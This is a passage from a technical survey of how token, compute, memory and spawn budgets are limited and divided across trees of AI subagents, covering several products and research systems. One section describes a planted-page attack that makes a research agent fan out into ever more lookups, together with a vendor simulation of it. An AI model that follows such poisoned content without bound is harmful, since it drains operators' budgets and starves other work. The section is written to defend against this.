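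Zheng and colleagues estimate that a controller running as an ordinary program takes tens of milliseconds to notice memory pressure and respond. They measured memory growing at up to 3 gigabytes a second, which is 150 megabytes in 50 milliseconds. To respond faster, AgentCgroup uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, checked programs into the kernel. When a group exceeds its limit, the eBPF program delays its requests for more memory, and it can freeze the group if that is not enough. Killing the whole container would lose the agent's context, and a second attempt might go differently. The researchers ran one task three times, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

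An agent can also state before running a command whether it expects the command to need much memory, and the wrapper sets the limit accordingly. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the wrapper returns a message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

The evaluation of AgentCgroup was small and used no live agents. The researchers replayed the recorded memory use of three runs, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times normal speed. Together the runs needed about 1,233 megabytes. With 1,100 megabytes available and no controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 megabytes available, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority run's memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

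So the experiment supports using in-kernel delays, but it didn't test whether agents make useful declarations or respond sensibly to the messages. Zheng's slides, also titled *AgentCgroup*, list further limitations, including that the prototype needs a modified kernel and that agents and tools must run on one machine.

A later comparison was less favourable to AgentCgroup. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, adapted it to compare with their own system for running many sandboxes, or isolated environments, on one server. Depending on the workload, 52–84% of tool calls ran at close to their normal speed under AgentCgroup, which did about as well as simply admitting more sandboxes than the server could hold. But the adapted version could not create a cgroup for each tool call and only simulated the agent's response to being slowed down, so it left out two of AgentCgroup's main ideas.

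TideSand comes closer to a single account of model calls and launched programs. One program on the server forwards all model calls and also reads every sandbox's cgroup four times a second. If a model's answer contains a demanding command, the program holds the answer back until the processor has spare capacity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slower model. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a server that reserved each sandbox's full allocation, and each call ran at a similar speed. Li and colleagues use the combined data for scheduling, but a supervisor could also use it to enforce a budget.

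### One number or several

Once both ledgers describe the same tree, the operator has to decide whether to enforce one limit or several. Tokens alone can't serve as the one number, because a token limit would not have predicted or prevented the memory peaks. Money is a better candidate. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the amounts used and p₁, p₂ and so on are their prices, a money budget M requires

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … ≤ M

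A vector budget instead sets a separate limit b for each resource and requires u₁ ≤ b₁, u₂ ≤ b₂ and so on.

A single budget in dollars lets an agent trade one resource for another. Suppose tokens cost $4 a million and processor time costs 5 cents an hour. With $2, an agent could use 500,000 tokens, 40 processor-hours or a mixture, whichever suits the task. Separate limits can waste part of a budget. If an operator allows $3 for tokens and $2 for processor time, a task that needs $3.50 of tokens and 50 cents of processor time fails, even though it needs only $4 of the $5 total.

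This flexibility is more useful when nobody can predict how spending will split between model calls and programs. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and calculated the share of total cost that came from the sandboxes' processors and memory. It was 16.4% for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. At those shares, a run that spends $5 on tokens costs about $6 with the first model and more than $19 with the last. An operator who limits only spending through the gateway could underestimate the total cost by a factor of nearly four.

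A sandbox provider may charge for reserved processors and memory even while the agent waits for a model. The bill then depends on the reservation's size and duration, so an estimate based on the kernel's usage figures would be too low.

Prices also change, which changes how much work a money budget allows. Li and colleagues compared models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using list prices from October 2026. The cheapest released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 costs 11.1 cents, about a fortieth as much. A $5 budget buys 1.1 million tokens from the November model and 45 million from the July model. The July model has a lower score, but GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, scores higher than both and costs 11.9 cents per million tokens. Amazon's prices for processor time stayed roughly flat. A money budget is fine for controlling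 spending, but an operator who wants to limit unsupervised work also needs a limit in tokens or actions.

Memory is the strongest case for separate limits. At one cent per gigabyte-hour, holding four gigabytes for two seconds costs about two thousandths of a cent, so no sensible money budget would prevent it. On a machine with one gigabyte free, the same use could crash another agent's work. A price based on amount multiplied by time doesn't reflect this damage, which depends on the amount held at one moment. The same is true of process slots. A wrong payment or a deleted file has no meaningful price per unit.

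Separate limits are harder to choose, however, because an operator who sets six limits has to guess six values. Peak memory in the AgentCgroup study ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes across tasks, so a single memory limit for all tasks would be too tight for some or too loose for most.

A mixed budget avoids most of these problems. Tokens, processor time and reserved machine time can share one spending limit because their costs can be added together. Memory, processes and external actions need separate limits, and the kernel can enforce those on memory and processes at the moment of use.

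## Limits on depth, breadth and number of agents

An operator can also limit a tree's resource use without measuring it, by capping how many agents the tree contains. A spawn limit can apply to the tree's depth (how many layers of subagents are below the root), its breadth (how many children each agent may start) or the total number of agents. In the running example, every new agent gets a fresh cap of 100,000 tokens, so the number of agents determines how many tokens the tree can use.

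### How large a tree can grow

Suppose each agent can start at most b children, and there can be at most d layers below the root. The first layer then has up to b agents, the next has up to b × b, and so on. The largest possible tree contains

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

agents. With b = 5 and d = 3, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. At 100,000 tokens each, they can use 15.6 million tokens.

| Children per agent | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
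|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

The bottom layer holds 125 of the 156 agents. Removing that layer leaves 31 agents, while lowering the number of children per agent from five to four leaves 85. Going from three layers to five raises the maximum from 15.6 million tokens to 390.6 million.

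Few trees will reach these sizes, because most agents start fewer children than they are allowed. But an operator sets limits for the runs that go wrong, and those runs can use the maximum.

### Why a concurrency cap does not bound the total

The formula is valid only if b counts every child an agent ever starts. Many limits count only the children currently running, so an agent can start another whenever one finishes.

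OpenAI's Codex can read a table and start one worker agent for each row. By default, it keeps at most six agent threads (the sessions of individual agents) open at once, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation. For a table with 1,000 rows, it still starts 1,000 workers, which would use 100 million tokens if each used 100,000. The cap only makes the job take longer. Each worker has 30 minutes by default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, so the job could take up to about three and a half days.

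A time limit on the whole run helps somewhat, because 20 agents can do at most 20 agent-hours of work in an hour. But the total number of tokens also depends on how quickly each agent uses them, and a model can read a long document in seconds.

### Which caps do bound it

A depth cap is not enough by itself, because the root can start any number of children. Neither is a breadth cap. Even if each agent may start only one child, that child can start one too, and the chain can continue indefinitely. The two caps together do bound the number of agents, provided the breadth cap counts finished children. To bound tokens as well, each agent needs a cumulative cap of its own, and resuming a finished agent must not reset it. If that cap is t, the whole tree can use at most

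t × (1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ)

tokens. A cap on the total number of agents in the tree is simpler. With at most N agents, the tree can use at most N × t tokens, whatever its shape. The limit of 1,000 agents per run for Claude Code's dynamic workflows is of this kind. If each agent had a cap of 100,000 tokens, a run could use 100 million.

A token cap limits breadth only weakly, even when an agent uses tokens each time it asks for a child. If each request takes at least 500 tokens, an agent with 100,000 tokens can start no more than 200 children, but three layers could still contain more than eight million agents. A script removes even this restriction, because a short loop can start a thousand agents with about as many tokens as it takes to start one. Lumer and Paul's recursive harness has a default depth limit of three, but the parent's script sets the number of subagents. If every agent started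 1,772 children, as a parent does for one of their documents, three layers would contain more than 5.5 billion agents.

None of these caps covers B's script, because it starts no agents.

### How software enforces a depth cap

Each agent needs a recorded depth, which the software sets and the agent can't change. The procedure is short:

1. The root has depth 0.
2. When an agent starts a child, the software gives the child its parent's depth plus one.
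3. If the child's depth equals the limit, the software leaves the spawning tool out of the child's list of tools.

An agent in the last layer is not given the tool for spawning agents. The model can only call tools on its list, so the agent has to do its work itself. OpenAI's *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a change to Codex's source code, implements this in a few lines by switching off the collaboration feature for any subagent whose depth has reached the configured maximum.

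Claude Code does the same except for forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of their parent's whole conversation. A fork at the depth limit keeps the spawning tool, but the tool returns an error. The tool is probably kept to save money, since removing it would make the fork's tool list differ from its parent's. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a fork can reuse the provider's stored processing of the parent's conversation because its instructions and tool list are identical to the parent's.

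OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, also withholds its spawning tools from agents at the deepest allowed layer. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the current limit overrides the role an agent had when it started. If an operator lowers the limit during a run, agents that are now too deep lose their spawning tools.

An agent without the tool for spawning subagents may still be able to start a second copy of the agent program if it can run shell commands. Unless the software checks for this, the copy starts as a new root with depth 0.

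### What Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw limit

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. In the June 2026 documentation, the default depth limit is 1, so the root agent can start subagents, but those subagents can't start their own. OpenAI advises keeping this limit unless a task needs recursive delegation, because a higher value can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out. It also warns that the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost risk of deeper recursion. At that time, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them.

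In OpenAI's source code, a newer version of Codex's multi-agent feature replaces the six-thread cap with a cap of four per session. The root counts toward that cap, leaving room for three subagents. According to OpenAI's guide, multi-agent runs through its API also default to three subagents at once, counted across the whole tree, with no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents.

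Claude Code's nesting rule has changed at least twice in 2026. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a vendor's article, only the main conversation could start subagents until version 2.1.172, released on 9 June. That version allowed five layers and had no setting to change the limit. In Anthropic's documentation as of November, the default limit is three layers, which users can change.

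Claude Code also stops Claude from starting another subagent while 20 are running in the session, but Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total number of subagents over its whole length. The limit of 20 doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. A resumed subagent counts toward the limit, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it, so more than 20 can run at once. Dynamic workflows have separate limits.

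As of October 2026, OpenClaw defaults to a maximum of five layers and five active children per agent. It also limits each agent to eight child runs at once, but with these defaults the limit of five takes effect first. OpenClaw applies both child limits to each agent separately, so a nested agent that starts children gets its own slots and does not share the root's.

| Product and date of documentation | Layers below the root | Limit on running agents | Most agents running at once, including the root |
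|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 subagents in total | 7 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 subagents per session | 21, or more after resumes |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 children per agent | 3,906 |

OpenClaw's limit of five permits up to 3,906 agents at once, about 186 times as many as Claude Code's limit of 20, though an ordinary computer would run out of memory long before reaching that number. Setting OpenClaw's depth limit to 2 lowers the maximum to 31. A September copy of OpenClaw's page listed "global concurrency" among the limits that apply to nested agents, but the October copy lists limits per session. Anyone who relied on a global cap may want to check whether their version has one.

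None of these defaults bounds the total number of agents that a session can start over time.

### Token and money caps that cover subagents

Of the three, only Codex has a documented token cap that covers all subagents. OpenAI added it to the source code in June 2026. rka-oai's *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (2026) describes it as a budget that all agent threads in one run share. The example configuration sets the limit at 100,000 tokens and gives the agents a reminder every 10,000.

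The same configuration lets an operator weight the tokens a model writes differently from the tokens it processes as input. Both weights are 1 by default, but the example sets the input weight to 0.1. Under the example's weights, a call with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens uses 6,000 of the budget, compared with 51,000 under the defaults. A limit of 100,000 could then allow almost a million input tokens.

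According to *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, every thread records its usage in the same ledger. Once the ledger is exhausted, each thread's turn ends when it next reports usage. In the running example, the four agents would share roughly 100,000 tokens, with some overshoot because a thread reports its usage only after each model call.

It is less clear which released versions include the cap. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, a June article by the blogger Daniel Vaughan, dates it to version 0.142.0, released on 22 June. His *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* dates it to an August test version of 0.150.0. The June article also uses a different name for the setting than OpenAI's code does. An operator should test the cap by checking that a run with a very small budget stops.

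Claude Code has a dollar cap, but only for runs without a user present. LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short* quotes Anthropic's description of it as the maximum "to spend on API calls before stopping". In Anthropic's example code, a run that exceeds the cap ends with a specific error. It is unclear from the quoted description whether subagents' calls count toward the cap. Subagents do count toward the usage limits of the user's account, but those limits cover all of the user's work rather than a single tree of agents.

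OpenClaw's page on nested agents lists no cap on tokens or money. Docker's agent software lets users limit the cost or working time of a session, and the run stops when it reaches the limit. Working time is the total time of all the agents' turns, so ten agents working in parallel for one minute use ten minutes.

### A poisoned source that multiplies the work

An attacker can also make a tree grow deliberately. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list for language-model applications, SC Media reports. One scenario in the list is agent-tool fan-out, in which an attacker plants a page that names many related topics. An agent told to investigate related topics looks up each one, and every result names more. If each result names five topics, three rounds of follow-up add 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 lookups,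 the same arithmetic as for a tree of agents.

The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent with no limits on recursion or calls. The agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A protected agent with a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker made one call, which cost 2 cents. The circuit breaker stops the run when it detects too much fan-out.

This vendor demonstration gives little idea of how much a real attack would cost, because the tool was simulated and Forcepoint chose both the price per call and the cap of 500 at which the unprotected run ended. The company said it had not yet seen this attack in the real world. The comparison also doesn't show which of the three controls stopped the protected agent after one lookup, or whether the same settings would let a legitimate research task finish.

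Still, the mechanism is plausible because the agent only has to follow its instructions. A depth limit might not help much if one page can list a thousand topics, since all of them are one step away. That case needs a limit on the total number of lookups.

Counting calls can also understate their cost. In OWASP's example, a session's cost per turn rises from about a tenth of a cent on the first turn to about 50 cents by turn 100, because the agent keeps rereading a growing history. If the cost rises evenly, the 100 turns cost about $25, whereas multiplying the first turn's cost by 100 gives about 10 cents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a guide to the list by the security company Citadelo, therefore recommends hard spending caps as well as circuit breakers for depth, loops and fan-out.

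### The case against tight limits

Spawn limits can also prevent useful work. According to OpenAI's explanation of subagent workflows, long conversations full of test logs and search results can make a model less reliable. A subagent keeps that material out of its parent's context, and it can benefit from having its own subagents for the same reason. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer subagent that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. With a depth limit of 1, the reviewer would have to check every finding itself, in the same context it used for the review.

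The best evidence of a benefit comes from Lumer and Paul's recursive harness, which gives every subagent its own files and tools. They tested it on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark that requires combining information from across documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. With GPT-5, the harness scored 81.36%, compared with published scores of 71.75% for a single coding agent using the same model and 64.38% for a system that makes recursive calls to a model without tools. The 95% interval for the gain over the coding agent is 4.2 to 14.8 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness scored 89.77%.

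This evidence supports using many subagents more than it supports deep trees. The researchers did not vary the depth limit, and the questions mostly require the same small judgement about each of many entries, which one layer of subagents could handle. They compared their results with published averages without rerunning the other systems, so the margin of error covers only their own scores.

The results for long documents are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It describes the gains as consistent across all lengths, but with GPT-5 the harness scored 53.3% on documents of 1 million tokens and 66.7% on those of 2 million and 4 million, all below the coding agent's overall average of 71.75%. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions, and the paper doesn't report the coding agent's scores by length, so it is unclear whether the method helps on long documents, where dividing the work should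 matter most.

Without token records for the GPT-5 runs, we also don't know how many tokens the extra accuracy required. Lumer and Paul expect subagents rereading shared text to be the largest recurring use of tokens. If each of the 1,772 entries in their 536,000-token document had its own subagent, and each subagent read 10,000 tokens of shared text, the subagents would read 17.7 million tokens in total, about 33 times the length of the document.

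Reusing stored processing could make much of this cheaper, and Lumer and Paul cite savings of up to 80% in earlier work. But *Spine* cites research showing that ordinary reuse fails when agents' inputs begin differently, even if the same text follows. To benefit, a parent would have to put the shared text first and each subagent's own instructions after it. *Spine* also notes that dividing a task more finely among agents takes more agent runs and more communication, some of which contributes little to the result.

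Such a task may still be possible under a limit on the number of agents, because the parent in the recursive harness decides how many entries each subagent handles. With 20 subagents in total, each would get about 89 of the 1,772 entries. This might reduce accuracy or barely affect it, but the experiment did not vary group size.

Limits on depth and breadth can leave fewer agents to work on a task than a limit on the total number alone. Suppose a task has 155 independent parts. If each agent can start five children and the tree can have three layers below the root, the tree can have 156 agents, but 31 of them are needed to start the others, which leaves 125 to work on the parts. If the only limit is a cap of 156 agents, the root can start 155 workers directly. The same cap also permits a deeper tree for a task that divides into stages, such as the review with a verifier for each finding.

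An operator who has a tree-wide cap on agents or tokens can therefore set depth and breadth limits a little above what the work normally needs. At that level, these limits rarely interfere with useful work but still stop a runaway chain before it uses up the whole budget. Concurrency caps should depend on what the machine can handle.

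## Dividing one budget among descendants

A cap on the whole tree limits its agents' total use but doesn't set each agent's share. Systems that divide a budget usually start from conservation, the rule that a parent's own use plus the quotas it hands out must never exceed what it received.

### Why conservation bounds the whole tree

Let Q be an agent's quota of some resource, u the amount the agent uses itself, and q₁, q₂ and so on the quotas it gives its children. Conservation requires

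u + q₁ + q₂ + … ≤ Q

A budget with several resources needs one such inequality for each. For an agent without children, the rule is simply u ≤ Q.

If every agent obeys the rule, each agent and everything below it together use at most that agent's quota. The proof is by induction and starts at the bottom of the tree:

1. An agent without children uses u, and u ≤ Q.
2. Now take an agent whose children all satisfy the claim. Its part of the tree uses u plus whatever its children's parts use. Each child's part uses at most that child's quota, so the total is at most u + q₁ + q₂ + …, which is at most Q.
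3. Repeating step 2 one layer at a time reaches the root, so the whole tree uses at most the root's budget.

The shape of the tree doesn't matter. A tree of 8,421 agents has the same bound as a single agent.

It is easy to leave out u. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) begins its proof with a rule that compares only the children's quotas with the parent's. That rule gives a bound of u + Q, which is too high, so the paper replaces it with the rule above. Under the first rule, a root with 100,000 tokens could give its children quotas that add up to 100,000 and then use 100,000 itself. If every agent did the same in a tree with three layers below the root, the total would reach 400,000.

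Allowances must also be zero or more. When a parent hands work to a child, *Concordat* subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances. A parent with 100,000 tokens could give a child −50,000 and end up with 150,000. The two allowances still added up to 100,000, but actual use could reach 150,000 because the child can't use fewer than zero tokens. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

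### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that no agent exceeds its quota. If a subagent with 30,000 tokens uses 35,000, the bound for its parent rises by 5,000, and so does the bound for every agent above it. When several agents go over, their excesses add up, so the whole tree can use as much as

root's budget + sum of all excesses

Agents can slightly exceed their budgets on their last model call. But if the software doesn't count the calls made by B's script, nothing limits B's excess or, therefore, the tree's total.

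Hierarchical charging, which cgroups use, can limit total use even when a descendant exceeds its quota. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, applies it to model calls and tool calls as well as to processor time and memory. If B goes 5,000 tokens over its quota, the root's counter includes those tokens, and the software can stop the tree when the root's budget runs out. This works only for use that the software counts.

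The proof above covers only a fixed set of quotas, but quotas can also change during a run. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime written at Amazon in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Lean verified that the total a group of descendants can spend stays within the budget of the agent at the top of the group. However, the theorem covers only one batch of loans from parents to children. The paper notes that later loans and returns need a further invariant, a condition that stays true after every step.

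A suitable condition for one parent is

own use + use by finished children + quotas of running children ≤ Q

Before the parent starts a child, the software checks that the child's quota fits within the parent's remaining budget. Suppose the child gets 30,000 tokens and finishes after using 12,000. The software then counts 12,000 tokens against the parent's budget instead of 30,000, which frees 18,000 for other work.

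### A shared pool or separate quotas

The simplest approach is to let all the agents draw on one shared pool, as in the joined account described earlier. Any agent can then use what the others don't need. But in that example, once B's script had emptied the pool, the root couldn't even combine the results that A and C had already produced.

With separate quotas, the operator might first hold back 10% for the root. That leaves 90,000 tokens, or 30,000 each for A, B and C. The script's calls use 2,000 tokens each, so it can make 15 calls if B spends nothing else. If B has already used 12,000 tokens on its own reasoning, the script can make only nine. Either way, A and C each keep their 30,000 tokens and the root keeps its 10,000. To enforce this, the gateway needs a separate key for B.

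Quotas can leave tokens unused, though, even when another process needs them. Suppose A and C need only 10,000 tokens each, while the script has a good reason to make 25 calls. The script stops at 15, even though A and C leave 40,000 tokens unused.

Returning unused tokens helps with this. In Agent Contracts, the framework by Ye and Tan, whatever a finished agent has not used goes into a pool together with the reserve:

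available = reserve + sum over finished agents of (quota − use)

Once A and C finish, the pool holds 10,000 + 20,000 + 20,000 = 50,000 tokens. The script needs another 20,000 for its last ten calls, which leaves 30,000 for the root. Returning tokens to the pool is safe only if nothing A or C started can still use them.

| Arrangement | The script needs 25 calls, A and C need 10,000 tokens each | The script never stops by itself |
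|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | Everyone finishes | The script uses all that is left, and everyone stops |
| Fixed quotas | The script stops after 15 calls, with 40,000 tokens unused | B loses 30,000 tokens, and the others finish |
| Quotas with returns | Everyone finishes, but the script has to wait | B can also use up returned tokens if the software grants them automatically |

An operator can also combine a pool with individual caps that add up to more than the total, as Linux allows for cgroups. If A, B and C may each use up to 50,000 of the 100,000 tokens, one runaway script leaves at least half the budget for the rest, but two can still use all of it.

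A system can keep its total token use within a limit without returning unused tokens. Khan wrote a Rust library that lets a program pass a budget on but not copy it. A program that uses a budget after giving it to a subagent won't compile. If a program discards a budget, the remaining tokens are lost, which can only lower the total used. In 60 delegation tests with 180 child budgets, no total or child's share exceeded its limit.

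### Equal, proportional and negotiated shares

Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide what remains after the reserve.

Equal division gives each of n agents (B − reserve) / n, where B is the total budget. It suits tasks where nobody knows which part is hardest.

Proportional division weights each agent's share by the expected difficulty of its part. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the agents in the running example get 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000 of the 90,000 tokens.

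In a negotiated division, each agent requests an amount, up to a cap, and a coordinator decides how much to grant. Suppose the budget is 90,000 tokens, and A asks for 20,000, B for 80,000 and C for 30,000. A cap of 40,000 halves B's request, and the three requests then fit the budget exactly. Without a cap, an agent that overstates its needs could take tokens from agents that estimate theirs accurately.

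Agent Contracts typically reserves 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected use. As *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out, a message of m tokens uses about 2m tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. Suppose the root writes a 500-token task for each of three subagents, and each sends back a 1,500-token report. If the root reads all three reports in one turn, it uses 6,000 tokens, 1,500 for writing and 4,500 for reading. If the reports arrive separately and the root takes a turn after each, it rereads the earlier reports every time, so it reads 1,500, then 3,000, then 4,500 tokens. Including the 1,500 tokens it wrote, the total is 10,500, which already exceeds the 10,000-token reserve.

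Equal shares can also all be too small. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports an example in which the budget was a number of trial runs for improving an agent's instructions. Dividing 64 runs evenly among four parts of the instructions gave a success rate of 65.7% on 134 household tasks, not significantly better than the unimproved agent's 64.2%. Using 32 runs on one important part gave 76.1%. Using all 64 on that part gave 72.4%, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and on a second benchmark concentrating the runs didn't help significantly. Subagents may have a similar threshold, since one that needs 8,000 tokens just to read its material gets nothing done with 5,000.

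### How much the choice of split matters

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, compared several ways of splitting a budget on 150 programming problems. Their system works in four phases: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code and revising it. They measured what each problem cost without a limit, then divided half that amount among the phases. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and those for proportional and equal shares were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

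| How the system divided the budget | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No limit, for comparison | 0.572 |
| Calculated from estimated benefits | 0.540 |
| In proportion to each phase's usual spending | 0.529 |
| As a language model proposed | 0.504 |
| Equal shares | 0.48–0.49 |

Equal shares did worst because the phases need very different amounts. Without a limit, revision accounts for 70.8% of total usage. But on a question-answering task with three phases, equal shares did about as well as the calculated split, and the language model's proposal did clearly worse. The model gave about two thirds of the budget to the first phase and left too little for the last. In the programming test, it gave roughly half the budget to revision for easy and hard problems alike.

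The calculated split also uses a language model, but asks it for something narrower: how many tokens each phase would need to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. Software then fits a curve to the answers,

quality = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

where x is the money spent on the phase, a is the highest quality it can reach and b determines how quickly it gets there. In the simplest version, the software picks the shares so that one more cent would add the same quality in every phase. A phase gets nothing if even its first cent would add less than that. The version with the best score at half budget multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them, because a failure in one phase can ruin the whole result.

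At half budget, making this estimate used about a third as much as the budget, which the table doesn't deduct. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen took the estimate out of the same budget, the calculated split still beat the model's proposal with a budget of 80% of what a run usually uses. At 50%, its advantage on the question-answering task was no longer significant. Proportional shares look more practical for an operator who has records of similar runs, since they scored almost as well and need no extra model call.

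The study also found that 30.2% of the budget went unused under the language model's split because some phases couldn't spend their shares, compared with 20.1% under the calculated split. A variant that redivided the money partway through brought no improvement. These results all come from phases that run one after another and might not hold for parallel subagents.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan write an agent's conditions of work as a contract with seven parts:

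C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

In an agent's contract, I is the input it receives and O the output it must deliver. S lists the tools and skills it may use, R its quota of each resource, and T its time limit. Φ (phi) contains the criteria for success and Ψ (psi) the conditions that end the work early. An agent that delegates part of its task writes a contract for each subagent, and the quotas in those contracts must together fit within its own. Software outside the agents adds up consumption after each action and halts an agent that has reached a limit.

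In the coding experiment, one agent wrote Python programs and another tested them and asked for revisions. The pair attempted each of 70 problems twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and the agents' prompts stated how much remained. Without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens without a contract to 3,461 with one.

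The token quota probably caused little of this saving. Runs under contract used on average about a fourteenth of the 50,000-token quota, with a standard deviation of around 3,200 tokens, so few can have come near the limit. The lower cap on rounds and the budget reminders are more likely causes, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Without contracts, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the difference.

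The success rate was 52.9% with contracts (37 of 70 problems) and 60.0% without (42 of 70). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test with 70 problems can easily miss a real loss. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 16 percentage points worse with contracts to 2 points better.

A second experiment tested conservation directly. Three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked in turn on each of 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report no conservation violations in the 50 runs. Yet in one of those runs, an agent with a quota of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it.

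Both statements are true because they concern different quantities. Ye and Tan define conservation as a limit on total consumption, but in this experiment the software enforced it when allocating quotas, by checking that they added up to no more than 100,000. The agent's overrun didn't change any quota, so it didn't count as a violation. If the quotas in that run added up to the full 100,000 and the other two agents used all of theirs, total consumption would have been 116,000. The paper doesn't give the actual figure.

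Correct software should therefore produce a count of zero whatever the agents do, so this result shows that the allocation code worked in 50 runs. The overrun is more informative about enforcement because it shows that the monitor does stop an agent, in this case 40% past its quota. Report quality also varied less with contracts, by a factor of 26.7, but the factor falls to 1.4 if one disastrous run without contracts is excluded.

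### Checking a plan before it runs

If the plan for a task names every agent and its quota in advance, software can check conservation before any agent uses a token. Talluri and colleagues built such a check into a system for writing code. Each agent has limits on rounds of its loop, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. The software goes through the plan once. At each parent, it adds the parent's own expected use to the children's limits for each of the six, and it rejects the plan if any sum exceeds the parent's limit. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of agents and links between them.

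Their example has one parent and three children.

| | Rounds | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's limit | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Child 1 | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Child 2 | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Child 3 | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Children together | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The children take all 30 rounds and all 100 tool calls, so under the corrected rule the plan is valid only if the parent does nothing, even though it has 340,000 tokens left. The rule also adds up the children's seconds as if they always ran one after another. If they ran in parallel, they would need at most 120 seconds, so the check could reject a plan that would finish in time.

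The guarantee assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget, that every search of the code ends within a fixed number of steps, and that an agent has a finite number of choices at each step. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because the same model call can produce a short answer or a long one. Without it, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that average use stays within the budget.

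They also derive a limit on the probability of a large overrun. For 50 rounds of at most 6,000 tokens each, the probability of going t tokens over is at most

e^(−2t² / (50 × 6,000²))

With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the probability of using twice the budget is then at most about 1 in 67,000. But for an overrun of 10%, the upper limit is 89%, which is almost no assurance. An operator who can't tolerate small overruns would have to hand out less than the full budget.

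The tests provide little evidence of how the check works in practice. One budget comparison takes less than a millionth of a second, which is negligible next to a model call. The system completed all five of its test pipelines, but they averaged only about 6,000 tokens each, less than the smallest preset quota for a single subagent. All the results come from a simplified stand-in for real coding tasks. The paper's main measured result, a drop in wrongly routed tasks from 30.1% to 8.2%, concerns choosing how to arrange the agents, not budgets.

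A check before the run also requires a complete plan. An agent that writes a script to start one subagent per entry in a document may not know how many entries there are until it opens the document. In that case, the software has to repeat the check at each new delegation, as Agent Contracts does.

### Ethereum gas

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called contracts (unrelated to Ye and Tan's), has used an inherited budget for years. Each operation uses some number of units called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets the most gas the transaction may use. One contract can call another, which can call a third, and all of them draw on that transaction's gas. A contract that runs out of gas fails, and the network undoes its changes. When a call finishes normally, its unused gas goes back to the caller.

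Dividing a budget among contract calls is easier than dividing tokens among agents for two reasons. The network charges for each operation before carrying it out, so a contract can't overspend. And a caller waits for its call to finish, so it never has several children spending at once, which is when the Unisys rule described earlier fails.

Originally, a caller could pass on all its gas. As RareSkills' *eip 150 and the 63 64 rule for gas* explains, each call used so little gas that contracts could have kept calling one another almost endlessly, so the network also limited the depth of calls to 1,024. Attackers could exploit that limit by nesting enough calls before calling someone else's contract that it started close to the limit. The contract's own calls would then fail even though it had plenty of gas, and if it didn't check for such failures, it might record a payment it had never made.

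Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, proposed the rule that replaced this reliance on depth. A caller with g units of gas can pass on at most

g − ⌊g/64⌋

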